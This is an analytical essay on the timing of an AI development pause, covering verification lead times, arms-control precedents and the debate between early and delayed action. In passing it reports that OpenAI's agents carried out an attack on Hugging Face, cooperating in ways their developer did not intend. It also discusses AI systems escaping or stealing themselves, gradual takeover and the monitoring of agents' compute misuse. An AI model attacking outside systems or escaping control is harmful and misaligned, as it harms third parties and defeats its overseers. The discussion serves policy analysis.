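In the ABC poll, 65 per cent saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. Politicians who respond to the more common concern will not necessarily do much about extinction. For example, a law could stop companies from replacing workers with AI while still letting the leading developers use AI to build more capable AI. The 73 per cent who saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems are a more promising source of support, since rules against stolen models and uncontained agents would improve security and help with a pause.

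States could also respond to opposition to data centres with specific safety conditions rather than bans. A state could approve a site on condition that the owner reported large training runs, installed power meters that inspectors could read, and agreed to an emergency shutdown procedure. Residents would still want something done about their electricity bills. But the state already controls these approvals, and it would be setting the conditions when the developer badly wants permission. Inspectors would also have access before anyone needed to order a pause.

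## Fallbacks that strengthen only if someone builds them

Some parts of a fallback improve without anyone planning for it. Companies make AI better at writing software, reading satellite images and finding flaws in chip designs because customers pay for these abilities, and inspectors can then use them too. Other parts have to be built deliberately. A state that wants an emergency shutdown procedure at a data centre has to ask for it before an emergency. However good the models get, someone still has to train inspectors, pass a law that lets an agency halt AI training, and agree with Chinese officials on what counts as a violation.

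People tend to judge a fallback as if someone had already built it, so they can easily confuse the two kinds of growth. By 2029, AI may be able to design an excellent monitoring device for data centres, but if nobody has manufactured and installed it by then, a government that orders a pause in 2029 will have to do without it.

### Counting back from the emergency

A fallback's lead time determines the latest date that work on it can start. Suppose that verification tools take 24 months to build, that an agreement takes 18 months to negotiate, and that both happen at the same time. Suppose also that clear warning of the danger comes six months before governments need the agreement. Engineers must then start building the tools 24 months before the agreement is needed, which is 18 months before the warning.

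If the need arose in January 2030, engineers would have to start in January 2028 and negotiators in July 2028. The warning would come only in July 2029, so a government that waited for it would get its tools 18 months too late.

The start date depends on whichever task takes longest:

| Assumption | Total lead time | Start this long before the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Tools take 24 months and talks 18, in parallel | 24 months | 18 months |
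| Talks begin only when the tools are ready | 42 months | 36 months |
| AI halves the time for the tools | 18 months | 12 months |
| AI halves the time for the tools, but talks take 30 months | 30 months | 24 months |
| Installing equipment and training inspectors adds a year at the end | 36 months | 30 months |

Using AI to cut a year from the engineering work on tools brings the agreement forward by only six months, because negotiations then become the slowest step. Governments could also accept a cruder agreement that relies on more inspectors and requires some data centres to be switched off, but they would still have to negotiate it.

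Nobody knows in advance when the fallback will be needed. Suppose the need is equally likely to arise at any time in the five years from January 2028. If engineers start in January 2027 and finish in January 2029, they have an 80 per cent chance of being in time. If they start and finish a year later, the chance is 60 per cent. Suppose also that AI progress during that year raises the chance that the tools work from 60 to 70 per cent. The overall chance of success still falls from 48 to 42 per cent, so waiting for better tools weakens the fallback. Engineers who start early could also adopt better AI as it arrives, which makes waiting look even worse.

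Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. A two-year programme would have to start now to have an even chance of finishing before that happens.

### How long arms control has taken

Eighteen months is short for an arms control negotiation:

| Treaty | Talks began | Signed | In force | From first talks to signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | October 1958 | August 1963 | October 1963 | 4 years 10 months |
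| SALT I (limits on missiles and missile defences) | November 1969 | May 1972 | October 1972 | 2 years 6 months |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | January 1993 | April 1997 | About 13 years |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty | November 1981 | December 1987 | June 1988 | 6 years 1 month |
| New START (limits on long-range nuclear weapons) | May 2009 | April 2010 | February 2011 | 11 months |

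Only New START took less than 18 months. Its negotiators could reuse many definitions and procedures from an earlier treaty, under which the United States and Russia had spent 15 years inspecting each other's weapons.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty shows how quickly governments can finish an agreement when most of the groundwork is done. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both sides, negotiators in Moscow completed the text in less than two weeks the following July. The two sides had already been discussing a test ban for almost five years, and they left out underground tests because they could not agree on the inspections needed to detect them.

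These examples are all successes, so they make negotiation look more reliable than it is. Governments spent six years negotiating an inspection system for the treaty banning biological weapons, then abandoned the talks in 2001.

Amodei has compared his proposed speed limit on self-improving AI to the SALT agreements and thinks it is barely possible, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). If talks on the limit took as long as SALT I, governments would have to start them two years before the warning. The limit would also be harder to verify than SALT I, because satellites could count missile silos but cannot detect whether a company is using a new model to build the next one.

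### The case for pausing as soon as possible

Katja Grace often hears that AI developers should pause at some point, but not yet. People who say this expect better AI to make a later pause more productive. Some also fear that pausing now would waste the public's limited patience or cause a backlash if nothing bad happens, and others think current models are harmless. Grace argued in 2026 that the opposite considerations are at least as likely to be right.

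She points out that nobody can stop AI development at the exact moment they choose, because stopping takes time and AI keeps advancing meanwhile. People also have trouble judging when the moment has come. Some models already seem somewhat dangerous, new ones are hard to assess, and by the time everyone is confident of the danger, it will be very late to start.

Grace also argues that one pause would make the next easier. Many people don't support a pause because they think it is impossible, and seeing one would change their minds. It would also leave in place the means to carry out another. She thinks something so important shouldn't be attempted for the first time when everything depends on it. She believes the public dislikes AI but feels powerless, and would demand more once it saw that institutions could control the technology.

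An early pause also leaves more room for mistakes. If someone cheats while AI is still far from the most dangerous level, inspectors have time to find out and respond, but the same violation just short of that level might be fatal.

Some of Grace's critics object that "pause now" is too vague to assess. It could mean a limit on the size of training runs, a freeze on data centres or an order to a few companies, and these have very different downsides. This is a fair criticism of the proposal, but much of her argument still holds. She asks people who already favour some later pause why they wouldn't have the same one now, and their answer would need to apply to their own version of a pause.

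Another objection is that governments can move faster than Grace assumes. On this view, an alarmed American government could tell the largest companies to stop before it had settled the details, which might achieve most of what a carefully designed domestic pause would. China would take longer, but the United States could threaten to restart if China refused to negotiate.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In the worked timeline, an emergency order might therefore add six months to the six months of warning, but engineers would still have to start on the tools a year before the warning.

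### Does an early pause use up goodwill?

The advocate of pausing later who made the tenfold guess compares pausing to spending a limited number of chips, so pausing early leaves fewer for a time when a pause would do more good. Whether this is right depends on what the chips stand for.

A company that pauses alone uses up its lead over competitors. If it is three months ahead and stops for six weeks, it loses half its lead and can't easily get it back. Several people who talk of having only a few months to spend seem to have this kind of pause in mind. In an international pause, everyone stops, so nobody's lead shrinks.

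Political goodwill is different, because a pause that produces something useful can increase it. The advocate accepts that an early pause could make a later one more likely, but worries that a pause today would produce nothing concrete. One of Grace's readers puts the odds that an early pause helps a later one at about 50-50. This reader fears that a badly timed pause would let China catch up and give opponents a good argument.

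Suppose, in line with the tenfold guess, that a pause today is worth 1 and a pause in two years is worth 10, and that the later pause has a 30 per cent chance of happening. Ignoring any other downsides, the early pause is worthwhile unless it reduces the chance of the later one by more than ten percentage points. If it raises that chance by ten points, the early pause's total value doubles. So even someone who thinks an early pause would achieve little directly should care a great deal about its effect on the chance of a later one.

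That effect may depend on the people who lose money as well as on voters. A halt to training barely changes most people's lives, but it costs investors and AI companies a lot of money, and those groups are well organised. An early pause would also teach them which officials to lobby and which arguments work.

A pause that prevents a disaster looks the same to the public as an unnecessary one, because no disaster happens in either case. This is another reason to give an early pause specific goals that people can check.

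The events of 2026 are some evidence against the idea that the supply of goodwill is small and fixed. After OpenAI paused in the summer, Altman still endorsed slower development in September, and Anthropic delayed its own training in November. But several alarming incidents also happened during those months, and they may have created more goodwill than the pauses used.

### What the Covid pandemic suggests

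The Covid-19 pandemic is an obvious test of Grace's claim that doing something once makes it easier to do again. Before 2020, most people probably accepted in principle that a dangerous epidemic might justify strict measures. Support for lockdowns fell as they continued, and some people now judge them more harshly than they did at the time. Opponents of lockdowns have had years to organise, and several American states passed laws limiting health officials' emergency powers. A government might now find it harder to impose another lockdown.

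In other ways, the world is better prepared. Operation Warp Speed showed how quickly the American government and companies could develop and manufacture vaccines, and officials could use the same approach again. Scientists learned a lot, and many people know how to work and study from home. If the next disease were visibly much deadlier, the public might also react faster than in 2020.

The pandemic therefore seems to have improved the tools while weakening the willingness to use some of them. A first AI pause could have the same effect. A pause would be less disruptive than lockdowns, which closed schools and kept families apart, because people could go on using existing AI while developers stopped training new models. But a pause meant to prevent a future danger would lack the visible justification that lockdowns had when the public could see Covid filling hospitals.

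The international response is less encouraging. Governments agreed to negotiate a pandemic treaty in December 2021, while COVID-19 was still killing thousands of people a day, but didn't adopt a text until May 2025. Even though everyone had experienced the pandemic, the negotiations took nearly three and a half years, far longer than 18 months.

### How quickly people stopped AI work in 2026

The US Commerce Department's export control order of 12 June took effect at once. Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline for everyone because it had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The Department lifted the controls on 30 June. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* notes that Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus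 4.8, stayed available.

Companies can also pause their own training quickly. Altman said the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). That report appeared nine days after OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible for the attack.

Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* quotes Amodei as saying that no safety or security incident prompted Anthropic's November delay. He also said the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, and that it would be extended if progress was unsatisfactory in January. Visible results like these fixes might build support for another pause, although the figure comes from the company itself.

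Outsiders have no way to check the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see the day training begins. It still treats the delay as real, because the company had told investors in October about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic released new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, so customers saw little sign of a slowdown.

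These cases show that stopping can take hours or days when one organisation controls the machines and intends to start again soon. For an international halt, governments that distrust each other would have to agree, and each would have to check companies it doesn't control. The halt would also have to last. One with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each month would have a 97 per cent chance of surviving six weeks but only a 30 per cent chance of surviving five years.

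Stopping access to a model without stopping its development could even be harmful, because independent researchers could no longer study it but the company could keep improving it internally.

Support among companies has not persuaded governments either. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the newsletter writer Alberto Romero reports that Trump opposed slowing down and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance and hold back China's AI.

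### Preparing without pausing

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose an alternative to both pausing AI now and doing nothing. Governments would avoid heavy regulation for the time being and rapidly build the ability to regulate well. Winter and Bullock assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that it will need some government oversight. They also assume that building the necessary institutions takes years, so governments that wait until the dangers are unmistakable will probably be too late to respond proportionately.

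The approach is radical in how much it would spend. Winter and Bullock think almost any realistic amount of money is justified if it might improve such an important transition, even for a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being wasted. They want governments to protect whistleblowers, expand government testing, hire more experts than they currently need, help companies guard their models against theft, and require companies to report on those models.

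Money alone won't build all of these fallbacks. Some may also need new laws, and Congress enacted only 27 in 2023. Governments must also compete for experts with private employers, who can pay many times more. Winter and Bullock suggest a reserve corps of private experts whom the government could call on in an emergency.

Government safeguards can also become outdated. California's SB 1047, a safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Within months, the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run for the model underlying its R1 system. Winter and Bullock propose letting a regulator update such definitions, since amending a law can take many months. Governments can also abandon their preparations. The Biden administration proposed requiring about five companies to send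 the Commerce Department regular reports on their most advanced models, but the plan ended after Trump revoked the executive order it was based on.

Winter and Bullock oppose a treaty banning frontier AI development and think it has no realistic chance in the near future. They argue that people who want such a treaty should still support their measures. This is persuasive, because negotiators and inspectors would need much of the same information and expertise. But a government that followed their plan might learn that it needed to halt training and still have no legal power to do so, because they deliberately leave new emergency powers out of the plan.

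AI employees have asked for something closer to a fallback. On 28 July, they published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement calling on the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. By the next day, it had more than 1,200 signatures from four leading companies, Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI responded that the world may at some point need to pace AI and that it hoped to help develop the means, according to Zvi Mowshowitz. Neither the employees' statement nor OpenAI's response specifies what level of danger should trigger a slowdown.

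Amodei's September essay adds a first step that a company can take alone. Outside evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access similar to an employee's, much as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. They could publish their findings without the company's editorial control. The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, which would need government help because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. The third is coordination with authoritarian governments. Because laws take time, Amodei wants companies to work on voluntary standards meanwhile, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

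Anthropic committed in September to bringing in evaluators and reached an agreement with METR in October. METR published its findings in November, including an estimate that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. A company can evidently set up some of the necessary oversight in two months. The quality of that oversight is less certain, since Mowshowitz writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

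IFP has the most detailed plan for building verification tools. It wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, to lead a consortium with industry. The consortium would set up hardware for testing monitoring devices, run prize competitions and coordinate construction of a data centre that inspectors could fully verify. IFP also wants American officials to use the existing dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, so that the talks could proceed alongside work on the tools.

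It recommends a budget of at least $84 million a year for CAISI. In 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent that much on capital investments in less than two hours.

IFP chose its 23 recommendations using five criteria. Each measure should:

- focus on serious and irreversible harms;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- have benefits even if automated AI research turns out to be safe;
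- avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that officials are likely to misuse.

These criteria make the measures easier to accept, but they favour the least controversial parts of a fallback. A test data centre meets all five fairly easily. A law letting the government halt training might fail the last criterion, and foreign inspections are a burden with little benefit if the danger never appears. A government could adopt everything on IFP's list and still have years of work left on the parts people are most likely to resist.

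### When preparation replaces action

Companies and politicians can use preparation to avoid a harder decision. A company that lets in evaluators can say it is taking the danger seriously while continuing at full speed. Infobae makes this criticism of Amodei's September plan. On its own, Anthropic committed only to letting others watch it, and any real slowdown depended on someone else. The November delay partly answers the criticism, but Anthropic's waiting period for new models is still far shorter than the one Amodei wants the law to impose on everyone.

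The importance of this objection depends on how likely an immediate pause is. Suppose a campaign for one has a 5 per cent chance of success. If preparation replaced that campaign entirely, the expected loss would be 5 per cent of the value of an immediate pause, and a modest improvement in a later, more useful pause could make up for it. If the campaign had a 40 per cent chance, the loss would be much harder to make up. Grace and her critics therefore disagree partly about what is politically achievable, even when they agree on what preparation would achieve.

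A programme to prepare for a pause should produce something that others can test by a set date. For example, inspectors could try to find an undeclared training run in a test data centre, or companies could practise stopping a run and proving to outsiders that it had stopped. Twice-yearly talks in which no one discusses a draft text are much less likely to shorten the lead time.

### Powers open to abuse

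Better-prepared officials may also act too readily. Winter and Bullock call this the danger of giving the government a hammer, and admit that they cannot rule out abuse. They would rely on oversight by elected politicians, and they prefer measures such as testing and information gathering, which inform officials more than they empower them. Most of their programme is therefore fairly safe, but an agency that can halt training needs stronger limits.

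They cite a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War to explain their caution about emergency powers. In their view, the government appeared to be using powers meant for foreign enemies and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic for its position in a contract negotiation. Yet a government might need the same powers, such as forcing a developer to change a model, in a real emergency.

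The June order raises a similar problem. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that officials were concerned about a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but that Anthropic said it had not seen evidence of a broad or universal method. Greenberg Traurig adds that Anthropic said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Outsiders had little basis for judging whether the officials were right.

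Some critics distrust even a well-designed regulator. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, argues that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never addresses how to align the officials who would control it. He also fears that large companies would write rules that only they could afford to follow. Others point to nuclear power, where regulators are blamed for accidents but get little credit for the plants they approve. An agency created to run a pause might have the same incentive never to end it.

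A law written in advance could deal with some of these problems. It could require officials to give their evidence in writing within days, let a court review it, and end the order automatically unless legislators renewed it. It could also target training directly, instead of using a rule about foreign nationals that ends up cutting off every customer. Without such a law, officials facing an emergency would probably use whatever power was available, as the Commerce Department did in June.

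## What a now-or-never argument must show

Many people who call for urgent action on AI say that the best option will soon disappear. To justify using an option immediately, their argument needs five premises:

1. The option would work if someone used it now.
2. It will stop working by a stated date.
3. Someone will need it.
4. No later option will do the same job.
5. Using it now will not damage better options later.

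If any of these is false, the conclusion doesn't follow. Imagine a woman staying on an island who says she must take the six o'clock ferry because a storm is coming. If the ferry has broken down, hurrying to the harbour won't help. If boats will run all night, she can take a later one. If the storm will miss the island, she doesn't have to leave, and if a helicopter can collect her in the morning, she can leave then. If the fare would use up money she needs for medicine next week, catching the ferry may hurt her more than the storm would.

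If each of the five premises has an independent 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them are true is about 33 per cent. That doesn't justify waiting, because the case for waiting has premises too. For example, a warning has to come in time, and whoever receives it has to be able and willing to act.

### Using an option or only preparing it

"Act now" can mean using an option or just preparing it. A long lead time may be a reason to start preparing an option this year. But a government doesn't have to use the option until shortly before it stops working, and by then the government may know whether it needs to.

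Preparation is also less likely to damage other options, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that much of it requires few resources, even if it turns out to be unnecessary. An argument that a country should train inspectors this year may therefore be sound without being a reason to halt AI development this year. Likewise, refuting the case for an immediate halt does not show that nothing is urgent.

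### Restraint before AI automates AI research

One common deadline is when AI systems do most AI research. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) calls this a "natural deadline" for preparing safety, security and governance measures. Its recommendations came from a two-day workshop with 20 participants from universities, industry, government and civil society.

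They define a company as having automated most of its research when working without AI agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its researchers and software engineers. Before that happens, they want developers to understand in detail how their systems are trained and tested, and to be able to catch AI agents misusing computing power.

They also describe a more dangerous threshold, at which AI agents with little compute and only a handful of people helping could, within about a year, become able to kill tens of millions of people or disrupt key government institutions. By then, developers should be reporting dangerous new capabilities to their governments quickly, and should have security good enough to stop expert thieves, or the AI itself, from taking the software.

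Anthropic may already have passed the lower threshold. If AI nearly doubles the company's pace, as METR estimated, doing without AI would cut that pace by almost half. Laying off half the researchers might slow the company less, because the others would have more computing power each. Yet OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training in the second half of 2026, so it is hard to argue that nobody can stop once AI does most of the research.

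The higher threshold is a better candidate for a last chance. Once AI crosses it, a stolen or escaped system could keep improving itself, and an order to its original developer would have no effect on it. But Clymer and colleagues say AI may never cross this threshold. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that AI systems improving their successors probably won't cause an explosion in capability, though he doesn't rule it out.

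Governments that missed the deadline would still have options, but worse ones. Scher and colleagues point out that once someone has trained an AI system that can automate AI development, limiting training is no longer enough. Governments would also have to control how people run existing models, which requires more intrusive inspections.

Stopping before AI automates research could also hurt the chances of a later pause, which might achieve more because AI would be doing the safety work. Securing a laboratory has no such drawback. Clymer and colleagues don't ask for a halt, and they describe their thresholds as "communication tools, not triggers for action". They see preparation as urgent because they think most safety practices need more than two years of it. That supports starting early on security and monitoring, but someone who wants to halt AI research before AI automates it needs further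 arguments.

One option does seem to disappear when AI takes over the research. Forethought suggests that machine learning researchers could form a union and refuse to work for companies or governments that cross certain red lines. A union would give them influence only while their employers need them. No later option would give them the same influence, and forming a union wouldn't commit them to using that influence at any particular time.

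### Winning before the lead disappears

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that democracies must reach superintelligence before China does. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he says they need a "healthy lead" of perhaps two years. The United States could then use some of that time for caution, such as a six-month delay at a critical moment. If the lead were only two months, he expects the country would race through the most dangerous period with no margin for safety.

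Leopold Aschenbrenner warned in June 2024 that American companies would leak key breakthroughs to China "in the next 12-24 months" unless they secured their laboratories. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes him as saying that the failure to protect this research would be "irreversible soon".

That period ended in June 2026. The theft of a training method can be hard to detect from outside, so the public can't reliably tell whether he was right. If the key breakthroughs have leaked, it is too late to protect them, and the argument is no longer a reason to hurry. If they haven't, anyone who repeats the argument needs to give a new date and a reason to believe it.

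The United States also doesn't seem to have the lead that Aschenbrenner wanted it to use. Scher and colleagues estimate that a six-month delay for safety would let the nearest Chinese company catch up. To follow his plan, the United States would have to keep racing until it had a longer lead, and only then slow down for safety.

The American advantage in hardware has been more durable. Aschenbrenner thought China had a reasonable chance of making AI chips at large scale within a few years, and he was somewhat surprised that high-bandwidth memory was not under export controls. A shortage of this memory is now Huawei's main constraint.

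Aschenbrenner thinks winning is necessary because superintelligence could produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. At that speed, a lead of two or three years would be worth at least 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress. In the 1991 Gulf War, a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed more than 3,000 tanks and lost 31. The comparison assumes that AI would speed up factories and weapons testing as well as research, and he acknowledges there could be many obstacles.

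He calls an international safety treaty "fanciful" because a country that broke it could gain a decisive advantage within months. But he also wants the United States to offer China a deal once it is clearly going to win. So his plan includes a later agreement if the United States gets far enough ahead.

Racing could make that agreement harder to reach. Aschenbrenner expects countries that fall behind to have a strong incentive to disable the leader's data centres before the leader becomes too powerful. He wants a large lead partly to avoid such a standoff, but pursuing that lead gives rivals more reason to race or attack.

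Amodei shares Aschenbrenner's concern about authoritarian states, but in 2026 he proposed that companies in democracies start slowing down together while keeping their lead. They agree on much of the danger but disagree about whether to use the lead to slow down now. Stronger security would help either plan. It is also the part of Aschenbrenner's case that best justifies starting immediately, because Clymer and colleagues think protection from the most capable attackers would take years to build.

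### A halt while chips are scarce and traceable

Scher and colleagues believe their proposed treaty would be technically sufficient to hold off superintelligence "if implemented today". They expect it to become less effective as chips spread, algorithms improve and governments build secret facilities, but they don't say when it would stop working.

They estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and the treaty's limit for unmonitored chips is 16 H100s. If a dangerous system needed 100,000 H100s today, a number chosen only for illustration, at that rate it would need fewer than 16 in about eight years. If the requirement fell 16-fold a year, this would take a little over three years.

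A single discovery could bring the date forward with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, by itself reduced the compute needed about sevenfold, equal to around two years of ordinary progress.

These are dates for starting the treaty, which would also restrict research on algorithms. If inspectors could enforce the restrictions, the compute requirement would fall much more slowly from then on.

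The treaty is not feasible today because governments don't want it. Scher and colleagues admit this, so they propose starting with transparency and measures that build confidence between countries, then adding stricter rules as political will grows. They make a good case for beginning that process soon. The case for imposing the complete treaty this year is much weaker, since nobody can do so.

A harsher option might also remain available for longer. Scher and colleagues discuss shutting down existing AI chips and the supply chain that makes them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Governments could still try this after it had become too difficult to check what each data centre was doing, but they would lose the benefits of existing AI, which the current proposal is designed to keep. For a while, then, waiting would make a halt more damaging but still possible.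 Even the harsher option would fail once ordinary computers were powerful enough to replace AI chips.

An early treaty also has drawbacks for later options. Scher and colleagues accept that it would give up the American technological lead and might expose sensitive information. Losing the lead might not matter much if the treaty lasted for decades, but if it collapsed after five years, the United States would face a closer rival, though it would have gained five years of safety research.

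### Hanson's case for waiting

The economist Robin Hanson thinks it is usually better to deal with problems after they appear. In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (2022), he describes a future in which AI develops much as energy and transport did, with many companies selling similar systems that improve gradually. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stopped sending cars to passengers, the firm would soon notice and replace it. An AI in charge of a company or an army could do more damage, but people already have ways of preventing coups by human managers and generals.

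Hanson argues that controlling a technology has usually required detailed knowledge of how it does particular jobs, and that people rarely have this knowledge far in advance. Money invested now will also pay for more work later than it would if spent today.

This argument can be strong. Suppose a foundation has $1 million to spend on research and a one in five chance of choosing the right problem. If it invests the money at 5 per cent for ten years, it will have $1.63 million and perhaps a three in five chance of choosing correctly. Waiting would then fund almost five times as much useful research on average, so it is better unless there is more than about an 80 per cent chance that the research will come too late.

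Hanson allows for exceptions, and in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019) he says the case for early work mostly comes down to showing that AI is one. In his 2022 essay, he considers the possibility that one team will make a few crucial discoveries and its AI will suddenly overtake all the others. Early work could be valuable if progress were this "lumpy", but he thinks the history of innovation makes that unlikely.

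In a LessWrong discussion of the essay, Kokotajlo replied that many people worry about an AI takeover without expecting sudden jumps. He imagined an Atlantis that gradually brings in European servants and craftsmen starting in 1500, but forbids its own people to learn how European technology works. By 1800, Europeans outnumber Atlanteans 100 to one and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo thinks the Atlanteans would be foolish to expect to stay in control just because the change was gradual and the Europeans began as their employees.

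Someone, apparently Hanson, replied that he could believe AI systems would become powerful but doubted that they would naturally form a coalition against humans. The attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can cooperate in ways their developer did not intend, but not that rival companies' systems would unite, since the agents all belonged to one company. The victim was also outside that company, whereas Hanson thought that one firm losing control of its AI would seldom threaten others, and that liability insurance could deal with the exceptions.

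Some of his other expectations have held up. Several companies still have models of similar ability, and no team is far ahead of the rest. But his argument now gives less support to waiting. In 2022, he could say that existing systems showed no inclination to mount a coup and that nobody knew much about what more powerful ones would be like. Researchers can now study several real incidents and the models involved, which is the kind of detail he wanted them to wait for.

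Dean Ball made a similar case against California's SB 1047 in *The Timing of AI Regulation*. He argued that evidence of danger would probably lead the federal government to act, and that it was better suited to do so than a state. After the July attack, the White House responded with a voluntary accord. Ball was right that evidence could move the federal government, but so far the government has not passed the binding law that might justify having waited.

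Evidence could also come too late. The Carnegie Endowment warned in 2024 that researchers might be unable to measure some risks well until systems that clearly posed them existed. Agreeing on the risks and developing good ways to manage them could take decades. *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares AI development to running towards a cliff in fog. This comparison is persuasive if AI becomes dangerous at a threshold nobody can see. If the danger instead grows through a series of limited accidents, Hanson's approach has a better chance of working.

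### Which work belongs early

Ord gave a more detailed answer in 2014, when he analysed the best time to work on existential risks, which threaten humanity's survival or its long-term potential. He called the main reason to wait nearsightedness. The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would help. But he also gave four reasons for doing some work early:

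- Course setting: finding out that a plan is wrong saves more effort if people find out sooner.
- Self-improvement: training and better organisation have longer to pay off.
- Growth: early work can attract money and people, who then do more work later.
- Serial depth: some projects have many stages that have to happen in order, like the floors of a skyscraper.

Ord thought that specific research done decades too early could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later. An hour spent on growth or choosing a better direction might be worth ten times as much. He was least sure about serial depth, because business examples suggested it might take only a couple of years.

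Applied to a pause, his approach would favour early work on choosing the right kind of agreement, training inspectors and recruiting experts. Technical staff could leave the tests for a particular AI system until they knew more about it.

The right balance between recruitment and direct work depends heavily on how much time is left. In 2014, Ord relied on a survey in which the median expert gave a 50 per cent chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. A group that grew by 20 per cent a year would be more than 100 times as large by then, but only 44 per cent larger after two years. If Kokotajlo is right that AI will probably automate AI research by the end of 2028, people should move from recruitment to direct work now. Nearsightedness is also less of a problem when the danger is two years away.

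Ord thinks that AI as capable as humans could easily be more than a decade away. In *Broad Timelines*, he argues that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, so people should plan work for a range of possible dates. For example, a government could have some officials prepare for a possible emergency halt in 2028 while others develop institutions that might not be needed until 2040.

Forethought adds that people can leave some problems to future AI. For example, searching for new drugs by hand has limited value if AI will soon do it much faster. But rules made early can last a long time. Forethought notes that the last significant international agreement on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years. This is a reason to discuss rules for AI early, but also to be careful, because a badly designed inspection system might last just as long.

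### Small chances of an enormous loss

A now-or-never argument can justify haste even if one of its premises is probably false. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction unless governments halt its development, and that a halt would have a 50 per cent chance of preventing this. Suppose also that waiting a year carries a 5 per cent chance of losing the option to halt. Waiting then adds 0.25 percentage points to the risk of extinction. With 8 billion people alive, that is an expected loss of 20 million lives.

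This is why the tolerable loss of feasibility in the break-even formula is so small when the possible disaster is very large. Scher and colleagues think a 10 per cent chance of extinction is enough to justify their treaty. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, acknowledges that 10 per cent is only experts' best guess but argues that regulators don't need precise figures to begin acting.

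Some people also count the loss of all future generations, and that loss can seem almost unlimited. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, argues that high estimates of existential risk tend to weaken this reasoning. In a simple case, every century carries a 20 per cent risk of extinction and each century that humanity survives is equally valuable. If humanity survives the present century, it can expect to last five centuries in total. Halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by ten percentage points, which is worth half a century of survival.

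If the risk is only 2 per cent a century, humanity can expect to last 50 centuries once it survives this one. Halving the present risk now raises the chance of survival by one percentage point, which is again worth half a century. Believing that the world is more dangerous therefore doesn't make the same proportional reduction more valuable. The value is enormous only if the risk later falls to a very low level and stays there. The estimate of 20 million lives doesn't depend on this assumption, since it includes only people already alive.

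### When deadlines conflict

The same calculation can support the opposite policy. Bostrom answers the slogan that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence by pointing out that everyone also dies if nobody does. About 62 million people die each year. If we generously assume that superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, a four-month delay would lead to about 20 million deaths, the same number as in the example. Aschenbrenner could similarly multiply a small chance of permanent dictatorship by an enormous loss and conclude that the United States must not slow down.

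This problem also affects Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite happiness outweighs any earthly loss. One objection is that another god might punish them for that belief, so the same reasoning would also support not believing.

Suppose a halt would reduce the chance of extinction by a and increase the chance of permanent dictatorship by b. If both outcomes are equally bad, and so bad that ordinary drawbacks hardly matter, the halt is worthwhile when a is greater than b. Because the size of the loss cancels out, describing how terrible both outcomes would be doesn't help someone who thinks a and b could each be anywhere from 1 to 10 per cent. That person needs better evidence about a and b.

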